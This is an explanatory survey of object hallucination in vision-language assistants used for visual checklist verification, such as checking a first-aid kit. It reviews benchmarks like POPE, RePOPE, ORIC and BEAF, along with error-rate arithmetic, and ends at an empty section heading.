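# When vision-language assistants confirm items that are not there: object hallucination in visual checklist verification

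## What a false confirmation is and how it is counted

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. An assistant is a product built on such a model. One use of assistants is visual checklist verification, which means deciding, for each item on a list, whether an image shows it.

Suppose a volunteer photographs an open first-aid kit and sends the photograph to an assistant along with the packing list. The list has ten items, including bandages, gauze, tape, gloves, scissors and tweezers. The elastic loop that should hold the scissors is empty, but the assistant ticks every item. The other nine ticks are right, and the volunteer closes the kit without replacing the scissors.

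A false confirmation is a report that an absent item is present, such as the tick beside the scissors. The opposite error, reporting a present item as missing, is a false absence report. False confirmations are one form of object hallucination, in which a model states that an object is in an image when it is not. Object hallucination also includes objects a model mentions unprompted, such as when captioning a photograph. With a checklist, the user supplies the name of the object, and the model only has to agree or disagree.

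### From pixels to a yes or no

The software first cuts the photograph into small squares, or patches. Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* that a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, then passes them all through layers that mix information between patches. The language model handles the resulting visual tokens much as it handles pieces of text. Patch sizes differ between companies. OpenAI's guide to image inputs, which covers GPT-6 Astra, gives a patch size of 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 patches. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives 28 by 28 pixels for the Claude models.

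Large photographs are often shrunk before this step. A picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 2,576 by 1,449 on Anthropic's high-resolution models, and to a smaller size on its other models. Even on the high-resolution models, a safety pin 30 pixels wide in the original would shrink to about 20 pixels, narrower than one patch. For small objects, OpenAI advises developers to choose the setting that keeps the original resolution.

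*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the model receives the developer's standing instructions, then the visual tokens, then the user's question, all as one sequence. The model then scores every entry in its vocabulary as the possible next piece of text, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities. If "Yes" has the highest score and the software always picks the top entry, the answer is yes.

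Researchers can read these scores directly in models whose weights are public. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, use the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

at the first word of the answer. A positive margin favours yes, and its size shows how strongly. The margin can shrink a good deal without the answer changing, which is why a count of right answers can miss a loss of visual support. *CLOSE* (2026) takes account of the several spellings of each word. It adds up the exponentiated scores for all forms of "yes" (call the sum Y) and for all forms of "no" (N), and takes Y / (Y + N) as the probability of yes.

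When an assistant writes out its reasoning before answering, each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The same happens when it completes a checklist in one reply, so by the tenth line its input includes the nine ticks it has already written.

A vision-language assistant answers by predicting the next word, which doesn't require it to locate the item in the image. Pixels showing scissors will raise the score for "yes", but so may a scissors-shaped loop, a red cross on the lid, or the wording of the question. By contrast, an open-vocabulary detector, a vision model that looks for any object named in text, has to return a location and a confidence score. Detectors also make mistakes, such as drawing a box round the tweezers and labelling it scissors, but the box shows where the mistake is. Some early vision-language systems worked partly like detectors. Vo describes encoders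 that first picked out candidate regions and then computed a representation of each. Asking an assistant for coordinates as well as an answer gives a person something to check, though the model produces the coordinates as text too, and Anthropic describes Claude's as approximate.

### What can push the answer towards yes

A language prior is what a model expects from its training and the preceding text, regardless of what the image shows. For example, a large body of training text will include many lists of first-aid supplies with scissors in them. *NoLan* (2026) reports a test of where such expectations enter in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still study widely. On photographs where the complete model hallucinated an object, its vision encoder alone could tell with high accuracy whether the object was there. The visual information was therefore available, but the language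 side failed to use it or outweighed it. This is good evidence about a mechanism in one small, old model, but weak evidence about how often newer models fail.

Co-occurrence is the tendency of certain objects to appear together, which can lead a model to infer one from the other. POPE, a 2023 benchmark of yes/no questions about photographs, includes a set of questions based on it. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) gives the examples of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene and about a refrigerator in a kitchen. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses generated pictures in which the scene, or a person's posture, implies an object that is not there. An inventory lists things that belong together, so the rest of the picture suggests every absent item, even though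 nobody designed the list to have this effect.

Yes bias is a tendency to answer yes more often than the images warrant. Chan and colleagues measure it as the share of yes answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. On three of their benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes more than 90% of the time, although yes was correct for only about half the questions. In principle, yes bias differs from a language prior. A prior about first-aid kits makes yes more likely for scissors and less likely for a surfboard, while a pure yes bias makes yes more likely for both. A real packing list contains only plausible items, so a tester would have to add some implausible ones to separate the two effects.

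### Missing, hidden and out of frame

The empty loop is a case of an object missing from a scene. A part missing from an object is a different case, because the object is still there and recognisable. If the kit's torch has lost its battery cover, an assistant that confirms "torch" has made no mistake, and the checklist can catch the fault only if a line names the cover. Some items cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the photograph. The tweezers, for example, may be under the gauze or in a lid pocket outside the picture.

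For those items, "not visible" is correct, but "not there" may be wrong. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) is a benchmark built around this distinction. It permits three answers: the photograph supports the claim, it contradicts the claim, or a careful person could not decide. Most of its questions are about visibility. The answer to "Is the laundry basket visible in this photo?" is no when the basket is just outside the frame. If the question is whether there is a basket in the room, the same photograph supports neither a yes nor a no.

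The distinction between "not there" and "not visible" matters because people act on the answer. Tripathi has models give a reason with each negative or undecided answer, since the reason determines whether to move an obstruction, change the viewpoint, go closer or add light. None of these helps if nobody packed the scissors. A photograph can support "not there" when it shows where the item would have to be, like the empty loop or a cut-out in a foam tray. For a bag of loose supplies, it can usually support only "not visible".

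This also affects how false confirmations are counted. If the tweezers are under the gauze and the assistant ticks them, the tick matches the kit, but the photograph doesn't support it. Researchers try to avoid such cases by establishing the correct answer for each image in advance, but this is difficult. Jiang and colleagues generated 800 images in which the target was meant to be absent, illegible or impossible to determine, and their own audit found 717 of them strictly compliant.

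A model offered a third answer may not use it. Lan and colleagues added an explicit "unknown" option to yes/no questions for seven open models. When the image was removed, six of them almost never chose it, and the seventh, InternVL3-8B, chose it 11% of the time. Under heavy visual noise, two models chose it in about four cases out of five, so the option had an uneven effect.

### Counting the errors

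The false confirmation rate is the number of false confirmations divided by the number of absent items asked about. The choice of denominator matters a great deal when few items are absent. For example, in a hypothetical checklist of 1,000 items, 20 are absent, and the model confirms 95% of the present items and 40% of the absent ones.

| Illustrative example | Model reports present | Model reports missing | Total |
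|---|---|---|---|
| Item is present | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Item is absent | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The model is right on 931 + 12 = 943 items, or 94.3%. A program that answered yes to every line without opening the photograph would score 98%. Only 12 of the model's 61 reports of a missing item are correct, about one in five, so a person who follows them up will mostly find the item there. The model also confirms 8 of the 20 missing items, a false confirmation rate of 40%. That rate is high but plausible. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported a removed part as visible in more than 40% of edited photographs.

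Some of these figures depend on how many items are absent. If the same model checks 1,000 items, of which 100 are absent, it correctly reports 60 items as missing and wrongly reports 45. More than half of its reports of missing items are now right, though its chance of error on a present or absent item has not changed. The false confirmation rate is 40% in both cases, so it is the better figure for predicting from a test how the model will perform in a storeroom, provided that the items and photographs are similar.

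Users usually care about whole kits. If a kit lacks two items and the errors are independent, the model has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance of catching both, and so a 64% chance of making at least one false confirmation. Independence is a strong assumption, since one blurred photograph can cause both errors. If the two errors always occurred together, the chance of a false confirmation would be 40%. For a complete kit of ten items, the model avoids any false absence reports only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), again assuming independence.

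A high false confirmation rate can come from a poor ability to tell present from absent, or from a readiness to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses it for a yes/no task in which models judge whether two photographs show the same animal. Let H be the share of yes answers when yes is correct, F the share when no is correct, and z the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Then

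d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, and a negative c indicates a bias towards answering yes. On a checklist, F is the false confirmation rate. The model in the example has H = 0.95 and F = 0.40, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.7. A d′ of 2 counts as strong in the biology benchmark, so this model distinguishes present items from absent ones fairly well, but it is also heavily biased towards answering yes.

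If the assistant's developers could remove its lean toward confirming items without changing how well it tells present items from absent ones, it would be right on about 83% of both present and absent items. On the 1,000 items, it would then pass 3 or 4 missing ones instead of 8, but it would wrongly report about 168 present items as missing instead of 49. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm from a missed item compares with the effort of a needless check.

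The simpler measure of yes bias, the percentage of yes answers minus the percentage of items present, gives the wrong result in this example. The model says yes to 93.9% of the items and 98% are present, so the difference is −4.1 points, which would suggest a lean towards no. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent items, the same model would say yes 67.5% of the time, 17.5 points too often. The measure makes sense on balanced tests, such as POPE and many similar benchmarks, but can mislead on a real inventory.

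The software that reads the answers can also introduce error. A model's vocabulary has separate entries for "yes", "Yes", and the same words with a space in front. Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 POPE questions, half of them about absent objects. When they counted the words the model produced, they found 182 false confirmations among the 1,500 absent objects, or 12%. When they instead compared the scores of two lower-case entries that the model never produced in that position, the count rose to 842, or 56%, even though the model's answers were unchanged. They could not establish whether any published result depends on this faulty rule, because none of the six papers they surveyed states how its authors read the answers.

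### Kinds of evidence

Benchmarks that ask questions about ordinary photographs cover thousands of cases and allow comparisons between models. However, they mostly ask about everyday objects, and only half of the objects in a balanced test are present, while a kit with one thing missing contains most of its items. In an edited-image test, researchers remove an object or part from a picture and ask the model whether it is there. These tests are better at exposing guesses from context because the object itself can't prompt a yes, although the editing can leave traces. Other experiments measure the effect of wording by changing the question while keeping the photograph the same.

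Studies of model internals can trace how a false confirmation arises, but they require access to the weights, so they mostly cover open models, which are often small and some years old. Tests on assembly, parts-counting and safety-inspection work most closely resemble real checklist verification, but their error rates may not apply to other equipment or cameras. Reports from use show that users encounter the error, but they give no rate because nobody counts the correct confirmations. Trials of remedies can show whether false confirmations fall, but they also need to count how often the model reports a present item as absent, since a model that always answers no never makes a false confirmation.

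## Benchmarks that ask about objects in ordinary photographs

Researchers were measuring object hallucination in image captions before vision-language assistants existed. The best-known measure from that period is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It consists of two ratios:

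CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

For example, one model's caption described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph contained no bench. The caption mentions three objects and one is absent, so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3 and its CHAIRₛ is 1.

Rohrbach and colleagues used COCO to establish what each photograph contained. COCO is a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects from 80 categories, such as person, laptop and dining table. A list of synonyms maps other words to these categories, so that "player" counts as a person. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. The models were captioning networks from 2018 or earlier, so these rates are now only of historical interest.

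CHAIR is better suited to captions, where the model decides what to mention, than to checklists. If a caption of the first-aid kit never mentions scissors, CHAIR does not show whether the model would have confirmed them if asked. The score also depends on how much the model writes. When Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA, an open model from 2023, for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", its captions grew by about 40% and its CHAIRᵢ rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

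### POPE's yes/no questions

That instability was one reason Li, Du and colleagues (2023) replaced captions with direct questions in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO photographs, each with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects that the annotators marked and three are about objects that they did not, so the correct answer is yes for 1,500 questions and no for the other 1,500.

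POPE has three versions, which share the same photographs and the same questions about present objects. They differ only in how Li and colleagues chose the absent objects:

- **Random:** three objects drawn at random from the categories missing from the photograph.
- **Popular:** the three missing objects that are most common in the whole collection.
- **Adversarial:** the three missing objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

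A pattern in captions motivated the adversarial version. In photographs containing a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the objects that four models hallucinated were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in COCO.

This version is the closest to a checklist, since the items on a packing list also belong together. The random version may ask about a giraffe in a photo of a kitchen, which tests whether a model will agree to anything, but few inventories include an item that out of place.

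Li and colleagues report five figures for each version. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and the yes ratio is the share that it answers with yes. The other three use the numbers of correct confirmations (TP, for true positives), false confirmations (FP) and false absence reports (FN):

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

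F1 is POPE's main score, but it does not count the absent objects that a model correctly rejects. A program that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.7%. The five figures do not include the false confirmation rate, but it equals twice the yes ratio minus recall because exactly half the objects are absent. For InstructBLIP, the best of the models that Li and colleagues tested, the rate on the adversarial version is 2 × 68.97% − 93.33% = 44.6%.

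The table shows false confirmation rates calculated from published results. The results for the first three models come from Li and colleagues, and those for LLaVA-1.5-7B come from Jayakumar and Thilak. The rest come from *RePOPE*, in which Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran newer open models on the original benchmark before correcting its labels.

| Model (year of release) | False confirmations, random | False confirmations, popular | False confirmations, adversarial | Present objects reported missing, adversarial |
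|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | 90.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% | 16.7% |
| InstructBLIP (2023) | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% | 6.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 2.9% | 7.5% | 12.1% | 21.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B (2024) | 4.0% | 15.3% | 24.1% | 6.5% |
| InternVL2.5-78B (2024) | 0.8% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 16.9% |
| PaliGemma2-3B (2024) | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Ovis2-2B (2025) | 3.3% | 10.2% | 16.3% | 11.3% |

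Every model confirms more absent objects on the adversarial version than on the random one, and most of the newer models confirm several times as many. Both versions use the same photographs, so apart from the labelling errors discussed below, the difference must come from the choice of absent objects. A false confirmation rate measured on random objects is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will confirm missing items in an inventory.

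The table also shows that models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors, which matters a lot to someone checking a kit. On the adversarial version, PaliGemma2-3B and Ovis2-2B have almost the same F1 (86.6% and 86.5%), but Ovis2-2B confirms nearly four times as many absent objects, while PaliGemma2-3B misses more of the objects that are there.

Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% under four wordings of the question. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA said yes to nearly everything, and a model that always says yes scores 66.7% under any wording. Their comparison with captions is more convincing, because it shows that two models rarely mentioned objects they had said were absent. InstructBLIP's captions included none of the 1,303 objects it had rejected, and MiniGPT-4's included only 5 of 1,445.

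### Questions whose answer is "none"

*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Lovenia, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of about 29,500 generated questions whose correct answer is a word such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". For example, a model asked where the spoon is in a picture without one should answer "nowhere". All ten models scored below 10% on a test set that combined NOPE with similar questions from older datasets.

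The scoring exaggerates the failure because it requires an exact match. Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge that a model gets no credit for replying "There is no spoon in the picture." When they accepted any of the negative words, the best model still reached only 17.9%. Models fine-tuned to answer questions about images did worse when the absent object was closely related to the scene, which agrees with POPE's adversarial results. NOPE is less like a checklist than POPE, though, because asking where the spoon is implies that there is one.

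### Errors in the answer key

POPE uses COCO's annotations as ground truth. To check them, Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on a label of yes, no or ambiguous for each question. Of the objects labelled present in POPE, 9.3% were not there and another 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The last mistake closely resembles the co-occurrence errors that POPE is meant to detect in models.

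The labels for absent objects were better, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous overall. Problems were rarer in the random version (0.3% wrong, 1.3% ambiguous) than in the harder popular (2.6% and 4.4%) and adversarial (2.2% and 7.3%) versions. One would expect this, since an object that usually accompanies the others is more likely to be somewhere in the background, where an annotator can overlook it. Among the objects labelled absent, Neuhaus and Hein found people behind glass and a sliver of carrot in some coleslaw.

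These errors make POPE scores harder to interpret. On the adversarial version, a person who judged every clear case correctly would get an F1 of about 86% by answering no to every ambiguous question, and about 91% by answering yes. The 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested scored between 83.5% and 88.3%. A model in the upper part of that range could be close to perfect or could be making real mistakes that happen to match the annotators'.

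Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored the models again. The ranking by F1, averaged over the three versions, changed a great deal:

| Model | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 |

The models that rose in the ranking under the new labels were mostly cautious ones. InternVL2.5-78B had 254 false absence reports under the old labels and about 78 under the new ones, so most of its apparent misses were objects that were not clearly there. Models that said yes more readily fell, because the old labels had counted it as correct to confirm a motorcycle when the object was really a scooter. On the random version, InternVL2.5-26B's false confirmations rose from 60 to 111 when those cases counted as errors.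 The original ranking therefore favoured models that confirm too readily, which made it a poor guide for choosing a model to check inventories.

### Objects that the scene leads a viewer to expect

*ORIC* (Object Recognition in Incongruous Context; Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) makes the questions harder by choosing objects whose presence or absence is unexpected in the scene. In 1,000 questions, the object is present but does not fit the scene, such as a train in an office. Another 1,000 ask about absent objects that would fit, such as a ball on a baseball field. When shown a field without a ball, GPT-5 correctly said there was no car but wrongly said there was a ball.

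To find unexpected objects for one half of the benchmark, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a COCO photograph, without the photograph itself, and asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there. They kept the objects that were present but that GPT-5 had predicted would be absent. For the other half, which asks about absent objects, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They found the most similar other photograph, scored how well it matched the names of objects missing from the original, and kept the names with the highest scores. For example, a kitchen without an oven gets a question about an oven if a similar kitchen has one. The researchers manually checked 300 questions and found an error rate of 2%.

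*ORIC* tested 18 vision-language models and two open-vocabulary detectors, averaging the vision-language models' results over four wordings of the question. The F1 scores in the next table average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so they aren't directly comparable with the POPE scores above. The POPE column comes from the paper's supplement, and the error rates are calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

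| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on ORIC | False confirmation rate on ORIC | Present objects reported missing on ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% | 78.6% | 13.4% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0% | 79.6% | 15.3% | 25.5% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7% | 76.9% | 17.7% | 28.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 88.1% | 74.4% | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| OWLv2 (detector) | 86.5% | 72.0% | 18.6% | 36.9% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 85.0% | 72.5% | 44.9% | 8.3% |

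On ORIC, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B miss present objects more often than they confirm absent ones. They may not do the same on a real checklist, because the present objects in ORIC are ones that the scene makes unlikely, while the items present in a first-aid kit are expected there. The false confirmation rates are more relevant to checklists, because the absent objects in ORIC, like the items missing from a kit, are ones that the scene suggests.

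Another experiment measured the effect of an absent object's plausibility. When the researchers chose absent objects at random, GPT-5 falsely confirmed 3.9% of them. When they used CLIP to choose plausible ones, but still chose present objects at random, the rate rose to 15.6%. It rose from 2.9% to 16.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 14.5% to 47.0% for the detector Grounding DINO. The detector's result suggests that context can still mislead a model that has to draw a box, although its rate also depends on the confidence threshold, which was 0.25 here.

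One type of error in ORIC, which the researchers call set completion, closely resembles a failed inventory. The visible objects almost form a functional set, and the question is about the missing member. For each of the three best models, the researchers sorted errors that persisted under all four wordings. Of the 50 errors per model in the published breakdown, 8 to 11 involved set completion, 14 to 19 involved other co-occurring objects, and 23 to 25 involved the scene as a whole. Set completion made up only about 11% of the questions in the manual check, so it may cause more than its share of persistent errors. This is only a hint, because the counts are small and the errors also include missed objects.

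### Several photographs at once

An inventory often needs more than one photograph. A volunteer might photograph each compartment of a large kit and ask whether the scissors are in any of the pictures. Min, Kim and colleagues tested 29 models on questions like this in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference. Their benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 multiple-choice questions about whether objects exist, how many there are, what they look like and where they are. The existence questions include whether any picture contains a given object, which picture contains it, and which object appears in every picture.

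Min and colleagues made the questions harder by using small or partly hidden objects, using scenes that usually contain the absent object, and increasing the number of pictures. The following figures are accuracies on the existence questions.

| Condition | Average of all models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.4% | 91.4% | 83.0% |
| Misleading scene | 51.9% | 88.6% | 81.5% |
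| Small or hidden object | 51.5% | 78.4% | 80.7% |
| More pictures | 30.0% | 55.3% | 56.4% |

On MIOH, a misleading scene lowered GPT-5's accuracy by less than 3 points, while a larger set of pictures lowered it by 36. In ORIC, by contrast, choosing plausible absent objects had a large effect on GPT-5, but the two benchmarks use different question formats and choose objects differently. MIOH's accuracy also combines several kinds of error, including picking the wrong photograph and reporting an absent object, so these figures cannot be converted into false confirmation rates.

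In a further experiment, Min and colleagues asked about each picture separately and combined the answers, instead of asking whether any of the pictures contained the object. Every model they compared was more accurate this way. For a checklist, however, the risk of a false confirmation depends on how the answers are combined. If a model falsely confirms an absent item in 5% of photographs, with independent errors, and the user ticks the item whenever any of eight photographs gets a yes, the chance of a false confirmation is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. It would be safer to look at any photograph that got a yes before ticking the item.

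### Does POPE still separate models?

On POPE, GPT-5 and LLaVA-v1.6-13B are less than half a point apart in F1. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a gap this small gives a buyer no basis for choosing between them. On ORIC, the same two models are more than 4 points apart, and LLaVA-v1.6-13B's false confirmation rate is more than twice GPT-5's. POPE can still identify a poor model, such as one that answers yes to every question, but it no longer distinguishes well between good ones.

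Differences in procedure add to the problem. Jayakumar and Thilak collected the baseline scores that six papers report for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with no remedy applied, on the adversarial version of POPE. The scores ranged from 73.5% to 82.1%, although the model was supposedly the same. In their own runs, changing only the rule for reading the answer moved F1 by 6.1 points, and five of the six papers report an improvement smaller than that. A paper that tests its baseline and its remedy the same way can still measure a real gain, but POPE scores from different papers are not safe to compare, including those that developers of contrastive decoding and other remedies cite.

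Researchers were still using POPE in the second half of 2026, but often on old models. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026), from August, tests a new remedy on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, and *RelCheck* (2026), from September, uses the first version of LLaVA. The newest models with POPE scores in the supplement to *ORIC* are from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. None of these papers has a score for a model released since July 2026, so it is unclear whether POPE can tell the newest models apart, though this seems unlikely given how close the 2025 models' scores are.

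Asking about look-alikes is one way to make such questions harder. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) does this with 258 COCO photographs. For each one, a model chose an absent object that looks like something in the picture, such as a magazine when the picture shows a newspaper. When asked directly whether the look-alike was there, Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly said yes 19% of the time, and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B did so 26% of the time. With 258 questions, the difference could be chance. Both models confirmed about 98% of the present objects they were asked about, so poor photographs are unlikely to explain the errors. Look-alikes are a problem for inventories too, because a kit may contain two kinds of scissors or several sizes of the same dressing.

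### From a balanced test to an inventory

Half the objects in POPE and ORIC questions are absent from the photographs, a far larger share than in most inventories. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) includes a set of 9,000 questions with an even larger share, three absent objects for every present one.

The balance changes which model looks better. On the corrected RePOPE labels, averaged over the three versions, PaliGemma2-3B has an F1 of 92.9% and Ovis2-2B has 91.8%. Applied to 1,000 items of which 20 are missing, their error rates would give these results:

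| Model | Missing items confirmed (of 20) | Present items reported missing (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 0.6 | 97 |
| Ovis2-2B | 2.0 | 40 |

PaliGemma2-3B would catch nearly all the missing items, but someone would have to recheck about 57 more items that are present. F1 does not show this trade-off. Both models would probably wrongly confirm more missing items than estimated here, because a third of the absent objects used to measure these rates were chosen at random, and random objects are easier to reject.

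Arithmetic can correct for the number of absent items, as long as the model's behaviour stays the same. In these benchmarks, each question normally stands alone, so the model has no information about how many of the other objects are present. When an assistant completes a whole checklist in one reply, a long run of correct ticks might make another tick more likely, and a benchmark of separate questions cannot measure that effect.

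The object names also differ from those on a checklist. COCO's 80 categories are everyday objects such as chairs, cars and umbrellas, and include nothing like a torch's battery cover or a particular size of bolt. Li, Du and colleagues also point out that the developers of early vision-language models built much of their training data from COCO photographs. When they used an automatic segmentation tool to label the same photographs more finely, MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial version fell from 71.4% to 62.7%. The tool's own mistakes may account for some of the drop, but the result suggests that scores on COCO's broad categories overstate how well models handle more specific names.

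Benchmarks built on ordinary photographs cannot directly compare a scene that contains an object with the same scene without it. A model may confirm a refrigerator in one kitchen and reject it in another, but the two kitchens also differ in lighting, layout and other contents. ORIC partly addresses this by keeping the photograph fixed and asking about a different object, but then the object's name changes. An edited-image test keeps both the scene and the name and removes only the object.

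## Experiments that remove an object or part from the picture

In an edited-image test, the model answers the same question about two versions of one photograph, such as whether a first-aid kit contains scissors. The first version shows the scissors. In the second, an editor has removed them and filled the gap with what would plausibly be behind them, such as an empty elastic loop. If the answer changes from yes to no, the likely cause is the missing scissors, because the question and the rest of the picture are the same. If the model says yes both times, its first answer was correct but did not depend on the scissors.

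Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, named the four possible results:

| Answer with the object | Answer without it | Name in BEAF |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True understanding (TU) |
| Yes | Yes | Positive stubbornness (SBp) |
| No | No | Negative stubbornness (SBn) |
| No | Yes | Ignorance (IG) |

A benchmark that uses only original photographs would count the first two rows as equally correct. In an edited-image test, the false confirmation rate is the share of edited photographs that get a yes, or SBp + IG. Subtracting it from the share of originals that get a yes gives the effect of the object itself:

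(TU + SBp) − (IG + SBp) = TU − IG

Every model in BEAF had an ignorance score below 1%, so its true understanding score is almost exactly the difference between its rates of yes answers with the object present and with it removed.

Editing a picture to remove one object can also change a model's answers about other objects in it. Moon and colleagues call this indecision and measure it by counting how often those answers change. Ideally, it would be zero.

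### Removing whole objects

BEAF uses 500 COCO photographs from the set used in POPE. A segmentation tool outlined each object, and the inpainting program LaMa filled in the space it left. Annotators then checked for leftovers, such as a shadow or a cat's tail, and repaired or discarded any picture that had them. This produced 1,727 edited photographs. The models tested are all from 2023.

| Model | Yes, object present | Yes, object removed | True understanding | Indecision |
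|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 83.9% | 31.6% | 52.7% | 5.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.8% | 51.9% | 33.5% | 5.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.9% | 61.4% | 32.6% | 5.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 96.7% | 72.1% | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 96.4% | 72.2% | 24.3% | 6.4% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 95.5% | 84.7% | 11.1% | 6.1% |

In BEAF, LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 61% of the removed objects. In Jayakumar and Thilak's run on the adversarial version of POPE, it confirmed only 12% of the absent objects. Part of the gap arises because the model answered yes more readily in BEAF, where it also missed fewer present objects (6% compared with 22%). But it also distinguished present from absent objects less well in BEAF, with a d′ of about 1.3 compared with 2.0 in POPE. Removed objects therefore seem harder to reject than absent objects chosen from co-occurrence statistics.

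Shikra and InstructBLIP-7B confirmed present objects about equally often, but Shikra confirmed far fewer removed ones. Shikra's developers trained it to give the locations of objects, and Moon and colleagues suggest this training may help it judge whether something is there. The comparison included only one such model, so this is only a plausible explanation.

He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a larger test called ROHE. It has 5,504 pairs of photographs, each pairing an original with a copy from which one object has been removed. That object appeared only once in the original. The score acc is the share of originals that a model gets right, and acc+ is the share of pairs in which it gets both versions right. Subtracting acc+ from acc gives the share of pairs in which the model said yes both times.

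For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that difference is 99.8% − 39.2% = 60.6%, and BEAF's equivalent figure is 61.3%. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the two figures are 72.4% and 72.0%. The match is reassuring because the two groups edited different photographs. He and colleagues used COCO's 2017 validation photographs because some of those in the 2014 set, which POPE draws on, may have been in the models' training data. Such exposure could matter, since Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, masked objects in models' own training images and concluded that current models have a "training bias". But if memory of particular photographs were the main cause of LLaVA's errors, the BEAF and ROHE figures would probably differ more.

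Accuracy varied widely among the 13 models in ROHE. InstructBLIP-13B got both versions right in 9% of pairs, compared with 67% for LLaVA-1.6-34B and 68% for Monkey-Chat. The last two made different errors. Monkey-Chat answered yes to both versions in 18% of pairs and missed 14% of the objects in the originals, while LLaVA-1.6-34B answered yes to both in 29% and missed 4%. Models that take in more visual detail generally did better. For example, the higher-resolution version of SPHINX scored 54%, compared with 38% for the standard version.

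Accuracy also varied with the kind of object. LLaVA-1.5-7B got both versions right for 75% of animals but only 13% of appliances. An oven is easier to predict from a kitchen than a dog is from a lawn, which may explain the gap, but He and colleagues did not separate that effect from the objects' size or visibility.

*HII-DPO* (2026) reports that models of various sizes also mentioned removed objects when describing edited pictures, even though nobody had named those objects. It gives sinks in kitchens and trains on railways as examples of objects that models often mention because the setting makes them likely.

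Newer models still fail such tests, although less often than LLaVA-1.5. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 97.1% of questions about existence correctly on original images but only 57.7% on edited ones. In 36.5% of the edited cases, it gave the answer expected from prior knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 62.3%. But on questions about industrial images, GPT-5 did better on the edited versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so a large drop on household scenes does not imply the same drop in a factory.

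### Swapping one companion object

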